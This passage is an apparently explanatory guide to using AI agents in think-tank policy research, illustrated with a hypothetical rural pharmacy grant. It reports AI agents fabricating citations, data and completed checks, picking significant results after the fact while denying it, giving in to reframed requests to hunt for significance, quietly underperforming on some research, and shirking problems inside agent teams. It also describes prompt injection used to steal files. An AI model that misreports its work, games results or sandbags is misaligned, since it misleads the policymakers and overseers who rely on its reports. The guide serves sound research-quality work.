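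Results from November make the execution look much worse. Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner had an AI verifier check 1,000 APE papers. According to the article that Cowen quotes, every paper had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, which sometimes invalidated the main result. The Economist also worked with Refine, a firm that checks research, to review 100 papers chosen at random from those the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer found 4,158 issues, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error.

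The article warns against comparing the two exercises directly, because they used different checkers and "severe" in one may not match "grave" in the other. Even so, the gap between 84 percent and 10 percent is large for definitions alone to explain. The apparent conflict with *The Ideation Bottleneck* may have a simpler cause. That study worked from the text of the papers, and the text reads just as well when a regression uses the wrong column.

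Cowen also quotes a result from Michele Zampa of the Geneva Graduate Institute, who had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The AI papers did better in fields with plenty of earlier research than in fields with little, while the human papers did equally well in both. This should worry anyone who hopes to use agents to evaluate neglected policies, as Project APE set out to do, because those policies have the least earlier work to learn from. The evidence is suggestive at best, since an AI referee has its own biases, but it gives the fellow a reason to spend more time on the design when the literature search finds almost nothing.

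*HLER* (2026) presents its human-in-the-loop economics pipeline partly as a response to APE. It argues that full automation leads to invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether the data can answer the question. A fellow can often spot these problems at the second or third stop, before the agents start drafting.

### Running a policy model or writing a new one

Unlike Calder's grant, a tax credit that exists only in a bill has no history to study, so the think tank has to simulate it. The usual tool is a microsimulation model, which calculates taxes and benefits for each household in a sample, first under current law and then under the proposed law. The model multiplies the difference for each household by the number of real households that household represents, then adds up the results to get the cost of the reform.

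An agent can run an existing model or write its own. One existing model is PolicyEngine, an open tax and benefit model described in *policyengine* (Ahmadi et al., 2026). The agent changes the settings to match the bill, runs the model and tabulates the results. It can do the same for the whole economy with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve model behind the Econvitals simulator. To write its own model, the agent has to turn the law itself into code. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) covers four early experiments in using AI to do that for public benefit rules.

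Language models used to be poor at this kind of calculation. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best ones got fewer than a third of a set of simplified US federal tax returns right. They misused tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility. By the end of September 2026, the top model in PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, had an exact-match score of 95.0 percent. That test covers 18 tax and benefit amounts for each of 100 American households. The two tests are different, so their scores don't measure progress precisely, but models have clearly improved a lot. PolicyEngine also makes the models answer without tools, which is harder than working with the tools an agent normally has.

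A model that scores 95 percent could still ruin a cost estimate. If it is $2,000 out for one household in 20, always in the same direction, the average error is $100 per household, which is larger than the effect of a reform worth $60 per household. GPT-6 Sol also costs 2.7 cents per household, so calculating 50,000 households under two sets of rules would cost $2,700. An established model can repeat the same calculation on an ordinary computer for almost no money and will give the same answer every time.

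Tools matter even more when the rules change often. In June 2026, *Public Benefits Bench* (Vals AI, 2026) tested models on questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7 percent correctly. Skill with tools mattered more than prior knowledge. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had reached its ceiling.

The most useful test for a fellow would compare a model working alone with the same model running PolicyEngine. In *PolicyBench v2*, MaxGhenis (2026) set up that comparison in February, but the current version tests only models working alone. Its answer key also comes from PolicyEngine, so the 95 percent figure measures agreement with PolicyEngine, and a model that read the law correctly would be marked wrong wherever PolicyEngine misread it.

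An established model should be the default, since officials may already know it and critics can run it themselves. But no standard model covers Calder's pharmacies, and Claude had to write its own for the data-centre paper. When the agent has to write a new model, the fellow should have it test the model on cases with known answers before using it on the real question.

With either kind of model, the fellow has to approve the assumptions. Suppose a million families qualify for a $1,000 benefit. It would cost $1 billion if all of them claimed it and $600 million if 60 percent did. An agent can produce both estimates in seconds, but the fellow has to decide which one goes in the headline.

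### Who writes the text

Paperwright and Project APE both leave the writing to AI. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, delegates much of his other work to AI but doesn't use it for the content of his writing. In *One Nuclear Policy Thinker's Approach to AI Use* (2026), he describes an old laptop that runs day and night to coordinate about 40 research agents. He has also set up a personal "agentic think tank" whose agents have job descriptions. AI collects North Korean and Chinese state media for him, simulates missile trajectories, analyses data from war games and checks the facts in his drafts. He still finds most AI prose unenjoyable to read, though increasingly informative.

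Panda uses the time he saves on paperwork, transcription and travel plans to read and write more. He also asks models to state their confidence beside each claim, as an intelligence analyst would. Sometimes every claim comes back marked as low confidence, and he concludes that AI probably won't get far with that question. Azeem Azhar, who runs the research and media company Exponential View, has made a similar choice. According to the headline of Azhar and Swedback (2026), in *Model Behavior*, he has a team of agents but still starts nearly every piece by hand.

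Both men write under their own names for readers who want to know what they think. Much of a think tank report, by contrast, is reference material. People don't read a data appendix for its voice, and an agent that has kept good records can write a more complete one than a tired human would.

So the fellow can divide the report by its readers and write the few pages that a policymaker will read, which contain the main finding, the reasons to doubt it and the advice. Writing them also tests the fellow's understanding of the study, because a fellow who can't explain the comparison without opening the agent's draft probably hasn't understood it. This takes perhaps two days per report, and an organisation that can't spare the time is publishing too much.

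### Cost, access and confidential data

The AI models are cheap. Wheeler (2026), in *Adventures in using AI to write papers*, used leftover credits on a $20 monthly subscription to work on papers he had wanted to write for years. Only one took him more than a day, mostly because the models in that paper would run for over ten hours and then fail, until he had the AI switch to a faster one. Panda spends more than that on subscriptions and hardware, but says the cheapest paid plans would cover most of what he describes.

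A fellow who took $200 monthly plans from two companies would pay $4,800 a year, roughly what a research assistant on $55,000 earns in a month. The second plan lets a different model check the first one's work. It also keeps the think tank running if one company changes its prices, and Korinek advises researchers to stay flexible about providers. Checkpoints and referees also use model time, and the evaluation of *pAI-Econ-claude* doesn't establish that its more elaborate workflow is cost-effective. Commercial data could easily cost more than the models.

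Permission to collect data can be harder to get than funding. An agent can open almost any public web page, but a site's owner may not allow agents to read thousands of pages. Wallsten got NBER's permission before his agents read its public pages. Project APE avoids much of this problem by using only public data, but this limits it to questions that public data can answer. A think tank that did the same would gradually favour topics on which governments publish data in a convenient format.

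Calder's health department is lending its confidential payment records on the condition that the report names no pharmacy. If the agents use a model on a company's servers, every record they read is sent to that company. The department may not have agreed to that, so the fellow should ask before the first file arrives.

One solution is to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on an office computer. Panda runs four of these on a mid-range gaming PC. He uses versions altered to refuse less, for sensitive research questions that the big companies' models won't answer. A model small enough for such a machine will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones. The fellow could instead give a commercial model a fake table with the same columns as the real one, have it write the code, and then run that code privately on the real records, so that the model never receives the payment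 data.

The agent that handles confidential files should have no access to the web. Korinek warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A malicious web page could contain hidden instructions to send the files elsewhere, and an agent with access to both the files and the web might follow them.

The results need checking for the same reason. Many towns of under 5,000 people have only one pharmacy, so a table of payments by town would identify nearly every pharmacy in it, even without names.

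## How errors and bias enter the research

The Calder study could get through all seven stages and still reach the wrong answer. An agent might cite a paper that doesn't support the claim, compare the wrong towns, report only the result that looks good, lean towards the answer the fellow seems to want, or describe a check it never ran. Some of these failures are almost gone in newer models, but others are still common, and one or two may be getting worse.

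Published error rates may be out of date, because models change faster than studies of them appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results went online. For publications in 2026, the median was 531 days. A fellow who reads that AI gets one reference in ten wrong should first check which model was tested.

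### Sources that don't exist, or don't support the claim

Two reports by the consulting firm Deloitte drew attention to invented citations in 2025. Australia's employment department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Later that year The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health workforce plan for which the Canadian province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. The recommendations stayed the same in both cases. They may well have been reasonable, but a government that pays for evidence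 needs to know which recommendations have evidence behind them.

A language model working from memory writes references as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words, so it will give a plausible author, journal and year for a claim about pharmacy closures whether or not the paper exists. Newer models still do this. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found that 35.3 percent of responses from the five released in 2026 were fabrications, while only 31.8 percent were right in every detail.

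Letting the model search greatly reduces invented citations. Chen's paper on technology shares, which drew its literature review from search tools, had none. But search didn't remove the problem from every system of that period. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the addresses had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7 percent for deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and 4.8 percent for models that did a single search.

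*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in The Lancet that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The models improved over that period, so the rise probably reflects many more authors using them without checking the output. An agent can now find an invented reference in a real paper and copy it accurately.

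A real paper cited for the wrong claim is harder to spot than an invented one. Almost all the papers that agents cited in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test using unsolved biomedical questions, existed. Two AI judges read the titles and abstracts; one found that 10.6 percent didn't support the claim, and the other found 15.9 percent. At those rates, a report with 120 references would have 13 to 19 that don't support their claims. The test's questions are unusually hard, and an abstract can leave out the passage that supports a claim, so the rate for an ordinary policy report may be lower. Chen had about one such mistake in every 15 to 20 citations.

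Many of these mistakes happen when one agent passes its notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three deep research systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q. The part of AI-Q that copies passages out of single documents made mistakes in 3.8 percent of its output. The part that summarises everything a search returned made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences. Dropping a citation counts as a mistake here, so a sentence with a mistake could still be true. About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the agent that assembled the reports. Roughly 31 percent of that agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support.

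Searching for the title is usually enough to expose an invented reference, but someone has to open the paper to find out that a real one doesn't support the sentence citing it. Such a paper is often on the right subject but about a different group of people, or more cautious than the sentence that cites it.

### A convincing estimate from the wrong comparison

A study with accurate citations and correct code can still compare the wrong things. Suppose closures in Calder's eligible towns fell from 6 per 100 pharmacies a year to 5 after the grant began, while closures in towns of 5,000 to 10,000 people rose from 4 to 8. The estimated effect is the change in the eligible towns minus the change in the larger ones, (5 − 6) − (8 − 4), or 5 fewer closures per 100 pharmacies a year. That is well past the threshold of 3, and an agent could write a persuasive report about it.

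Now suppose a pharmacy chain with shops only in the larger towns went bankrupt in 2024. Without the bankruptcy, closures there would have fallen from 4 to 3, the same drop of one as in the small towns. The estimated effect of the grant would then have been zero, which is its true effect.

The commission's second comparison, with small towns in the neighbouring states, would expose this. If closures there also fell from 6 to 5, the estimated effect would be zero, and two estimates that should roughly agree would differ by 5. A chart by year would also show closures jumping in the larger towns in 2024 while hardly changing in the eligible towns. An agent that ran only the first comparison would have no reason to look for a bankruptcy.

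Models do seem good at heeding a warning that is already in the results. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of statistical results and varied the accompanying instructions. In one summary, an apparent effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for response length. The model got the substance right in all 120 attempts, even when the instructions pushed it to find something positive. But that summary included the test that the effect had failed, whereas there is no mention of a bankruptcy in the Calder table.

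Agents have also become good at carrying out a design that somebody else has chosen. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, the data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger. That study surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and in Pennsylvania, which hadn't. A stronger AI model reviewed thousands of Luna's analyses and judged 98.5 percent of them methodologically sound. But the experiment doesn't show how often Luna would have picked Pennsylvania as the comparison group, because Card and Krueger had already done so and the prompt told Luna what kind of comparison to make.

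### Many analyses, one result

The Calder commission asks for a pre-analysis plan because 20 independent tests of a useless policy, each at the 5 percent significance level, have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Tests on the same dataset usually overlap, which lowers that chance somewhat, but an agent can run several hundred tests in a morning, which raises it again.

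Gunsilius and colleagues measured how much this matters. They invented a job-support programme with 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to it at random, and simulated 100 datasets in which the programme had no effect. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers prompted the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told them to explore the data as they saw fit.

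When there is no real effect, a single test, run honestly, would come out significant about 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding 54 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna 98 percent. Each company's stronger model did better than its weaker one, but even the best model was wrong more than ten times as often as a single honest test would be.

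Testing eighteen independent outcomes would produce at least one false positive about 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). That isn't enough to explain Luna's figure, so Luna presumably also tried different subgroups, controls or other settings. Each analysis was fine on its own. When the researchers ran finished programs from a similar experiment on fresh data with no effect, the programs gave a significant result only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time. The false findings came from choosing which program to report after seeing the results.

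The agents' reports often acknowledged this, but usually not in the opening. Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests, and by their own count they had run a median of 312 to 378. But they never returned the adjusted figure as the headline finding. Depending on the model, 7 to 25 percent of the written reports on significant findings gave the adjusted figure in the opening. A policymaker who reads five pages of a ninety-page report would usually miss it.

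The prompt did invite a search by asking for one compelling finding, and the Calder commission leaves much less to search over because it names its outcome and comparison in advance. But requests like this are common, and subtler prompts can also lead agents to search. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused to hunt for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct, but went ahead when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

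The same model can also behave well on one task and badly on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported a false finding in 74 percent of the job-support datasets, but with the fast-food data its choice of analysis didn't depend on statistical significance. It looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the most striking one. It wrote that reporting the result with the smallest p-value would make the case seem stronger than it was. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.) The model sometimes recognised the fast-food study, but it behaved much the same after the researchers disguised the data, so memory probably doesn't explain its good behaviour.

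The test closest to a real think tank's work used survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, from 154,921 people in 46 countries. Gunsilius and colleagues, writing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked Luna to lead a policy brief with its most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for helping the unemployed, because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Support was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where immigrants' share of the population was 10 percentage points higher. In its log, Luna called the other five regressions a "breadth check" and denied that the results had driven its decision.

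The researchers then ran Luna many more times on parts of the data. Luna chose this analysis about 2.4 times as often when the result looked at least as strong as the original. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still below 0.05. A result that an agent has selected therefore isn't necessarily false, but it is weaker than it looks, and the denial in the log didn't show how much weaker.

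To an outside reader, a selected result often looks oddly specific, such as an effect on women's debts after 12 months in a programme meant to raise employment. Across many reports, selecting results produces a cluster of p-values just below 0.05, as Luna's repeated analyses of the fast-food data did.

### Leaning towards what the fellow seems to want

Luna gave the pro-immigration think tank a finding it would presumably have disliked. When the researchers repeated the request 20 times, 13 runs led with the same negative result. When the request came from an imaginary client on the other side, 11 of 20 runs led with it. Luna favored strong results, largely regardless of which side they supported.

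Older models' results did shift with the beliefs they were given. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief for or against immigration, then the same data and question. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. The final gap between the groups' estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration.

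The agents did this without obvious mistakes. An agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated a negative estimate as evidence, while one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed the same estimate to differences between countries and added controls. A competent economist might do either. Another AI reviewed the analyses across four topics and passed 86 percent of them, and most of the human experts passed 78 percent of a sample of 40. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that assigned personas led agents to different conclusions, and that discarding the runs that broke the rules narrowed the gap but did not close it.

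This failure is much less common with newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got much the same result with Sonnet 4.6. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents, 13 found a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

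An instruction to support a hypothesis can bias an agent's conclusions more than a stated belief in it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, running each agent 20 times. Telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis had no detectable effect on their estimates or conclusions. The researchers then told the agents to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 percent to 90 percent. Codex's share rose from 15 percent to 25 percent.

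In 12 of the 20 Claude Code runs, the plan had no rule for deciding what would count as support, and at least 10 of those runs went on to find support. Only three runs loosened a rule that they had. A fellow who checked only the estimates would have missed the problem, which was visible only by looking for the decision rule in the plan. Calder's commission has such a rule, with a threshold of 3 closures, so the warning sign there would be a conclusion that doesn't mention the rule.

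Pressure can also make a model too doubtful. Balani and Panda told their model to be "as brutally critical as possible" about a summary that showed a genuine, consistent effect. It wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none under a neutral request. When the summary came from a study too small to settle anything and the instructions demanded signs of significance, all 30 responses were wrong. Most erred in a less expected way, correctly declining to claim an effect but then treating the result as good evidence that there wasn't one. An AI judge scored these responses, and "no effect found" can be hard to distinguish from "no effect", so the contrast with the neutral request is more reliable than the exact figures.

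That contrast matters for the simulated referee, which is instructed to find fault. If the referee criticizes every result equally harshly, a revised draft can bury a sound finding under caveats, and the fellow may mistake those caveats for caution.

Recommendations leave more room for a political lean than estimates do. If Calder's grant costs $750,000 for each closure it prevents, one adviser might end it, another might limit it to towns with a single pharmacy, and a third might raise it. The choice depends on what a rural pharmacy is worth to the people who use it, which the study's regressions don't measure. A model asked for advice has to weigh that value against the cost, and it may leave that judgment out of its answer. The wording can lean too, since the same payment can be called "a subsidy to pharmacy owners" or "a lifeline for small towns".

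The immigration experiments scored estimates and conclusions, not advice, so their encouraging results don't extend to recommendations. One warning sign is a recommendation that would read the same if the estimate had been different.

### What an agent can reach

What an agent learns about a subject also depends on which websites it can access. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five AI tools search for articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Schultz had earlier compiled all 102 such articles he could find. The best tool found 42, and together the five found 57.

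The researchers then logged two of the agents in to a university library. The number of articles Codex found rose from 42 to 82, and the number Claude Code found rose from 15 to 79. Subscriptions accounted for much of the difference, though not all of it. The American Meteorological Society's articles are free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code. Without controlled library access, the five tools together found 78 percent of the articles published since 2020 and only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019.

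A think tank with one fellow may well have no library subscription, so its agents would lean towards recent work and free material. In Calder, they might use the pharmacy trade association's free reports and miss a sceptical article in a health economics journal because it is behind a paywall. A newer model can't fix this, because the paywall would block it too. The fellow might notice that a reference list has hardly anything older than five years, or that it never cites a well-known critic of such grants.

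A tool can read every article and still misjudge how much each one covers the topic. When Al Kalbani and colleagues supplied all 102 articles, three tools correctly identified the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in substance. But they also classed as substantial between 40 and 79 percent of the 84 articles that only mentioned it in passing. A literature review that relied on these classifications would make the evidence look much more substantial than it is.

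Some of the material an agent can reach was put there for agents to find. The hidden instructions in a prompt injection are one example. More simply, an interested party can publish a dozen pages, under several names, that all repeat the same false closure figure. An agent that finds the figure on one page and looks for confirmation would then find it on eleven others. Models do cite sites where anyone can post. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's citations went to Reddit, compared with under 1 percent for the other models they tested. When several sources give the same figure to the decimal point and none identifies who counted, the fellow should suspect that they have one origin.

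### Survey answers without people

Interviewing people is slow and expensive, so a fellow may be tempted to have a model answer in their place. The fellow could ask it for the views of 1,000 residents of rural Calder, specify their ages, incomes and politics, and have a table of results in minutes.

The answers are the model's guess at what such people would say. Alizadeh and colleagues note that in earlier research, models given a persona or a belief answered in line with it. The results look sensible because imaginary conservatives will sound conservative, but a survey is most useful when people don't answer as expected, such as when a real resident opposes the grant because she dislikes the pharmacist.

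Margins of error make the problem worse by making simulated answers look precise. With 1,000 randomly chosen people and opinion split evenly, the 95 percent range is about 3.1 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. Those ranges measure the random error in sampling real people. If the model's estimate for rural Calder is off by 12 points, asking it 100,000 times gives a very precise answer that is still off by 12 points. Better models may guess more closely, but their answers still won't come from a survey of real people.

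Simulated answers can be useful for testing whether a question is confusing before it goes to real people, but presenting them as a survey in the report is a serious failure. Readers can usually detect this from the methods section, which will give a sample size but no interview dates, response rate or explanation of how anyone was contacted.

### Reporting work that nobody did

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff launched HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and regular employees were all AI agents. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he recalls agents phoning him unprompted and claiming to have done things that day that they hadn't. He came to assume that about 10 percent of what they told him was made up.

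In *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) describes how the agent in charge of technology reported in detail that the app's performance on phones was up 40 percent, when no development work had taken place. Inventions like this went into the agents' stored memory, and the agents later recalled them as facts. Ratliff, the startup's only human executive, ended up with more work because he had to keep checking what was real.

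Ratliff was making a podcast, his 10 percent figure is an impression, and his agents' names and personalities may have encouraged them to chat about their day. They did build a working prototype within three months when he gave them enough structure. But tools built for research have done similar things. According to a news report in Library Learning Space, a team led by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Nihar Shah examined two systems that run machine-learning experiments, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. Both made up data, and both ran experiments several times and reported only the best outcome.

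In the Calder study, the equivalent would be a sentence saying that the result held up when the agents left out the largest county. Readers expect that sentence in this kind of report, which may be why a model writes it. If nobody ran the test, there will be no output file and no log entry for it.

Dividing a study among several agents adds another way for work to go undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both.

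Single agents put much more weight on catching cases than teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. On another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so greater capability doesn't reliably widen the gap, but there is no sign that it narrows it.

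The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they did see that the program was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Part of this is obedience, because each agent followed its instructions to build one piece.

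A problem can go unresolved at many points in a policy study. The agent cleaning Calder's licence records might notice that some closed pharmacies reopened the next day under a new owner, and leave the problem for the agent doing the estimates. The estimating agent might assume the cleaned table is correct, and the drafting agent never sees the licences. Afterwards, the fellow could find the concern in the first agent's notes, with no reply from any other agent.

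An agent can also do the work but do it badly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its newest models did weaker work on some kinds of research than on comparable tasks, without saying so. An earlier, less capable model had shown essentially no such difference. The finding concerned particular kinds of research, so it may not apply to a study of pharmacies. But if it did, the problem would be very hard to detect, because a cursory literature search returns a short list of papers, and so does a thorough search on a subject that few people have studied.

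## Checking the work before publication

Suppose the Calder draft is ready. The few pages meant for the health committee contain 40 claims, and the chapters and appendices behind them contain another 400, counting any number, quotation or citation as a claim. Agents can run five checks before a human spends much time on the draft: trace the claims to their sources, rerun the code, have another model recompute the estimates, compare the report with its pre-analysis plan, and review the draft as hostile referees. Outside readers and the fellow then go through it. The quick checks go first so that people don't spend hours on mistakes a script could have found.

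### Tracing claims to their sources

A checking agent starts with the provenance record, the log that ties each number, quotation and citation to its source or to the code that produced it. It opens every link and compares the sentence in the draft with what it finds there. This catches invented references, altered quotations and real numbers attached to the wrong group of towns. The agent should also copy the supporting passage next to each claim, because a fellow who has to search a 60-page source for each passage will soon stop checking.

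Tracing can't show that the source is right. If Calder's licence register is missing three pharmacies, every count taken from it will still trace back to the register. Tracing also misses omissions, such as a caveat that nobody wrote, because there is no link to follow.

The fellow then repeats some of the tracing by hand, checking all 40 claims in the committee's pages and a random 60 of the other 400. Even if all 60 hold up, the error rate among the 400 could be about 5 percent, or 20 wrong claims. At that rate, the chance of drawing 60 good claims in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives 3/n as the plausible upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks, which here is 3/60, or 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 300 clean checks, so a fellow who needs that much certainty might as well check all 400.

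A random number generator should pick the sample, because an agent asked for a representative selection might choose the claims it documented best. If the sample turns up an error, similar claims also need checking. A closure rate copied from the wrong year suggests that others were too, and an agent can recheck every number of that type in minutes.

### Running the code again

Next, an agent moves the replication package to a clean computer, runs everything from the raw files and compares the output with each number in the report. Much of this doesn't need a language model. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) describes a tool that runs a paper's code and searches the output for the paper's results, without using AI in that step. Lakens demonstrates it on two versions of a small classroom experiment, one with deliberate mistakes. The faulty version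 has results typed in by hand, drops a data point without mentioning it, and reports numbers that the code never computes. The Calder draft could have that last problem if it gave an estimate "without the largest county" that nobody had run.

The starting point of a rerun matters. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams fully reproduced 58.2 percent of the articles when they began with the final datasets, but only 28.4 percent when they began with the raw data, because they then had to reconstruct the cleaning and exclusions. A think tank whose agents logged every dropped row doesn't have to reconstruct those steps, so it should expect every number to match.

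In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language-model workflow to run this check on 4,452 replication packages from five leading journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78 percent. These are flags rather than errors confirmed by a person, and they could range from a misprint in an appendix to a wrong headline estimate. Refine's smaller check of papers from the top journals gives a better idea of severity, as it found a grave error in only about one in ten.

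Schwartz and colleagues also tested how far results depend on small amounts of data. In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested this way, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. Some of those estimates may have been close to zero, where even a small change is a large percentage. Still, the test takes little work, and Calder's agents could drop each town in turn to see whether the grant's effect depends on one of them.

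Code can also run perfectly and still be wrong, and rerunning it repeats the mistake. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) covered 110 papers in economics and political science. More than 85 percent of the results were fully reproducible, yet the checkers found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies.

Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist, argues in *Trust in data* (Bishop, 2026) that a replication package is only as good as its data and method, so a result can reproduce perfectly and still be unjustified. Her example is a 2020 study by Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, who later became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They asked whether NIH-funded research relied on newer ideas than other biomedical research. They treated words and phrases as ideas and dated each by the year it first appeared in the scientific literature.

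The data and code are public, so Bishop checked what the method had counted. It had counted one article, about multiple sexual partnerships among crack smokers, as 22 contributions. Six of them came from the word "spouse", because the word belongs to three categories of idea and the journal belongs to two categories of journal. Bishop couldn't find "crack", "cocaine" or "condom" anywhere in the database. She hasn't yet published her full reanalysis, so the argument over this study isn't finished. But rerunning the code would only have produced the same 22 contributions.

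### Estimates from a second model

Rerunning the original code would repeat any coding error in it, so a different model has to write new code to catch the error. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) show how to keep that second attempt separate. The agents in their 48-paper experiment never saw the original code, results or paper. Ordinary software then compared the two sets of results cell by cell, and a further step traced each discrepancy to its cause.

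For Calder, the second model would get the raw licence registers, the approved definitions and the plan. It shouldn't see the first model's estimates, because an agent that has seen them can keep adjusting its code until its results match. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) raises this problem for replications of published papers, which may match the original results by following the stated method or by trial and error.

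Wallsten routinely uses a second model to check his work. Claude carried out his study of research assistants and ChatGPT replicated it, while in his broadband study two models agreed on 561 of 563 results. Such agreement is good evidence against slips like merging the wrong years or reversing a sign, but it is no evidence that the study was well designed. Both models would compare Calder's small towns with the larger ones, as the commission specified, and both would report 5 fewer closures per 100 pharmacies even if a bankrupt chain had distorted the comparison.

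Disagreement between a reanalysis and the published result is harder to interpret than agreement. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that reanalyses by language models came within 0.05 of the published effect size for only 24 percent of studies, and within 0.20 for 50 percent, on a scale where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. Some of the reanalyses used data from later replications, and these matched the published result less often than those using the original data. A gap could therefore come from the original analysis, the model, the data or a method that two competent people would interpret differently.

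When the estimates differ, the fellow shouldn't assume that the second model is right. For example, the first might give a reduction of 3.4 closures and the second 2.7 because only one counts a pharmacy that moves across the street as a closure. The fellow has to decide whether a move counts, ideally before finding out which answer puts the estimate over the threshold of 3. If both readings are defensible, the report should give both numbers.

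### Comparing the report with its plan

A pre-analysis plan only helps if someone compares it with the report, and people rarely do. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34.3 percent of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. It also cites studies from several fields that found departures from the plan were common and often went unmentioned. Some researchers may not have noticed their own departures, because the comparison is slow and dull.

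This makes it a good job for an agent, but asking a chatbot whether two documents agree is a poor way to do it. Small changes in the prompt can change the answer. Cummins and colleagues mention a 2023 test in which a colon in the required output format shifted models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though newer models are probably less sensitive to such changes. If a model answers every question in one pass, an early mistake about the hypotheses may also affect its later judgement about the statistics.

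Their tool, RegCheck, makes the user choose what to compare. It then finds the relevant passages in both documents, and a language model judges whether they are consistent. The user sees the passages word for word and can overrule the model. Economists are also studying this use of AI, for example in *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026).

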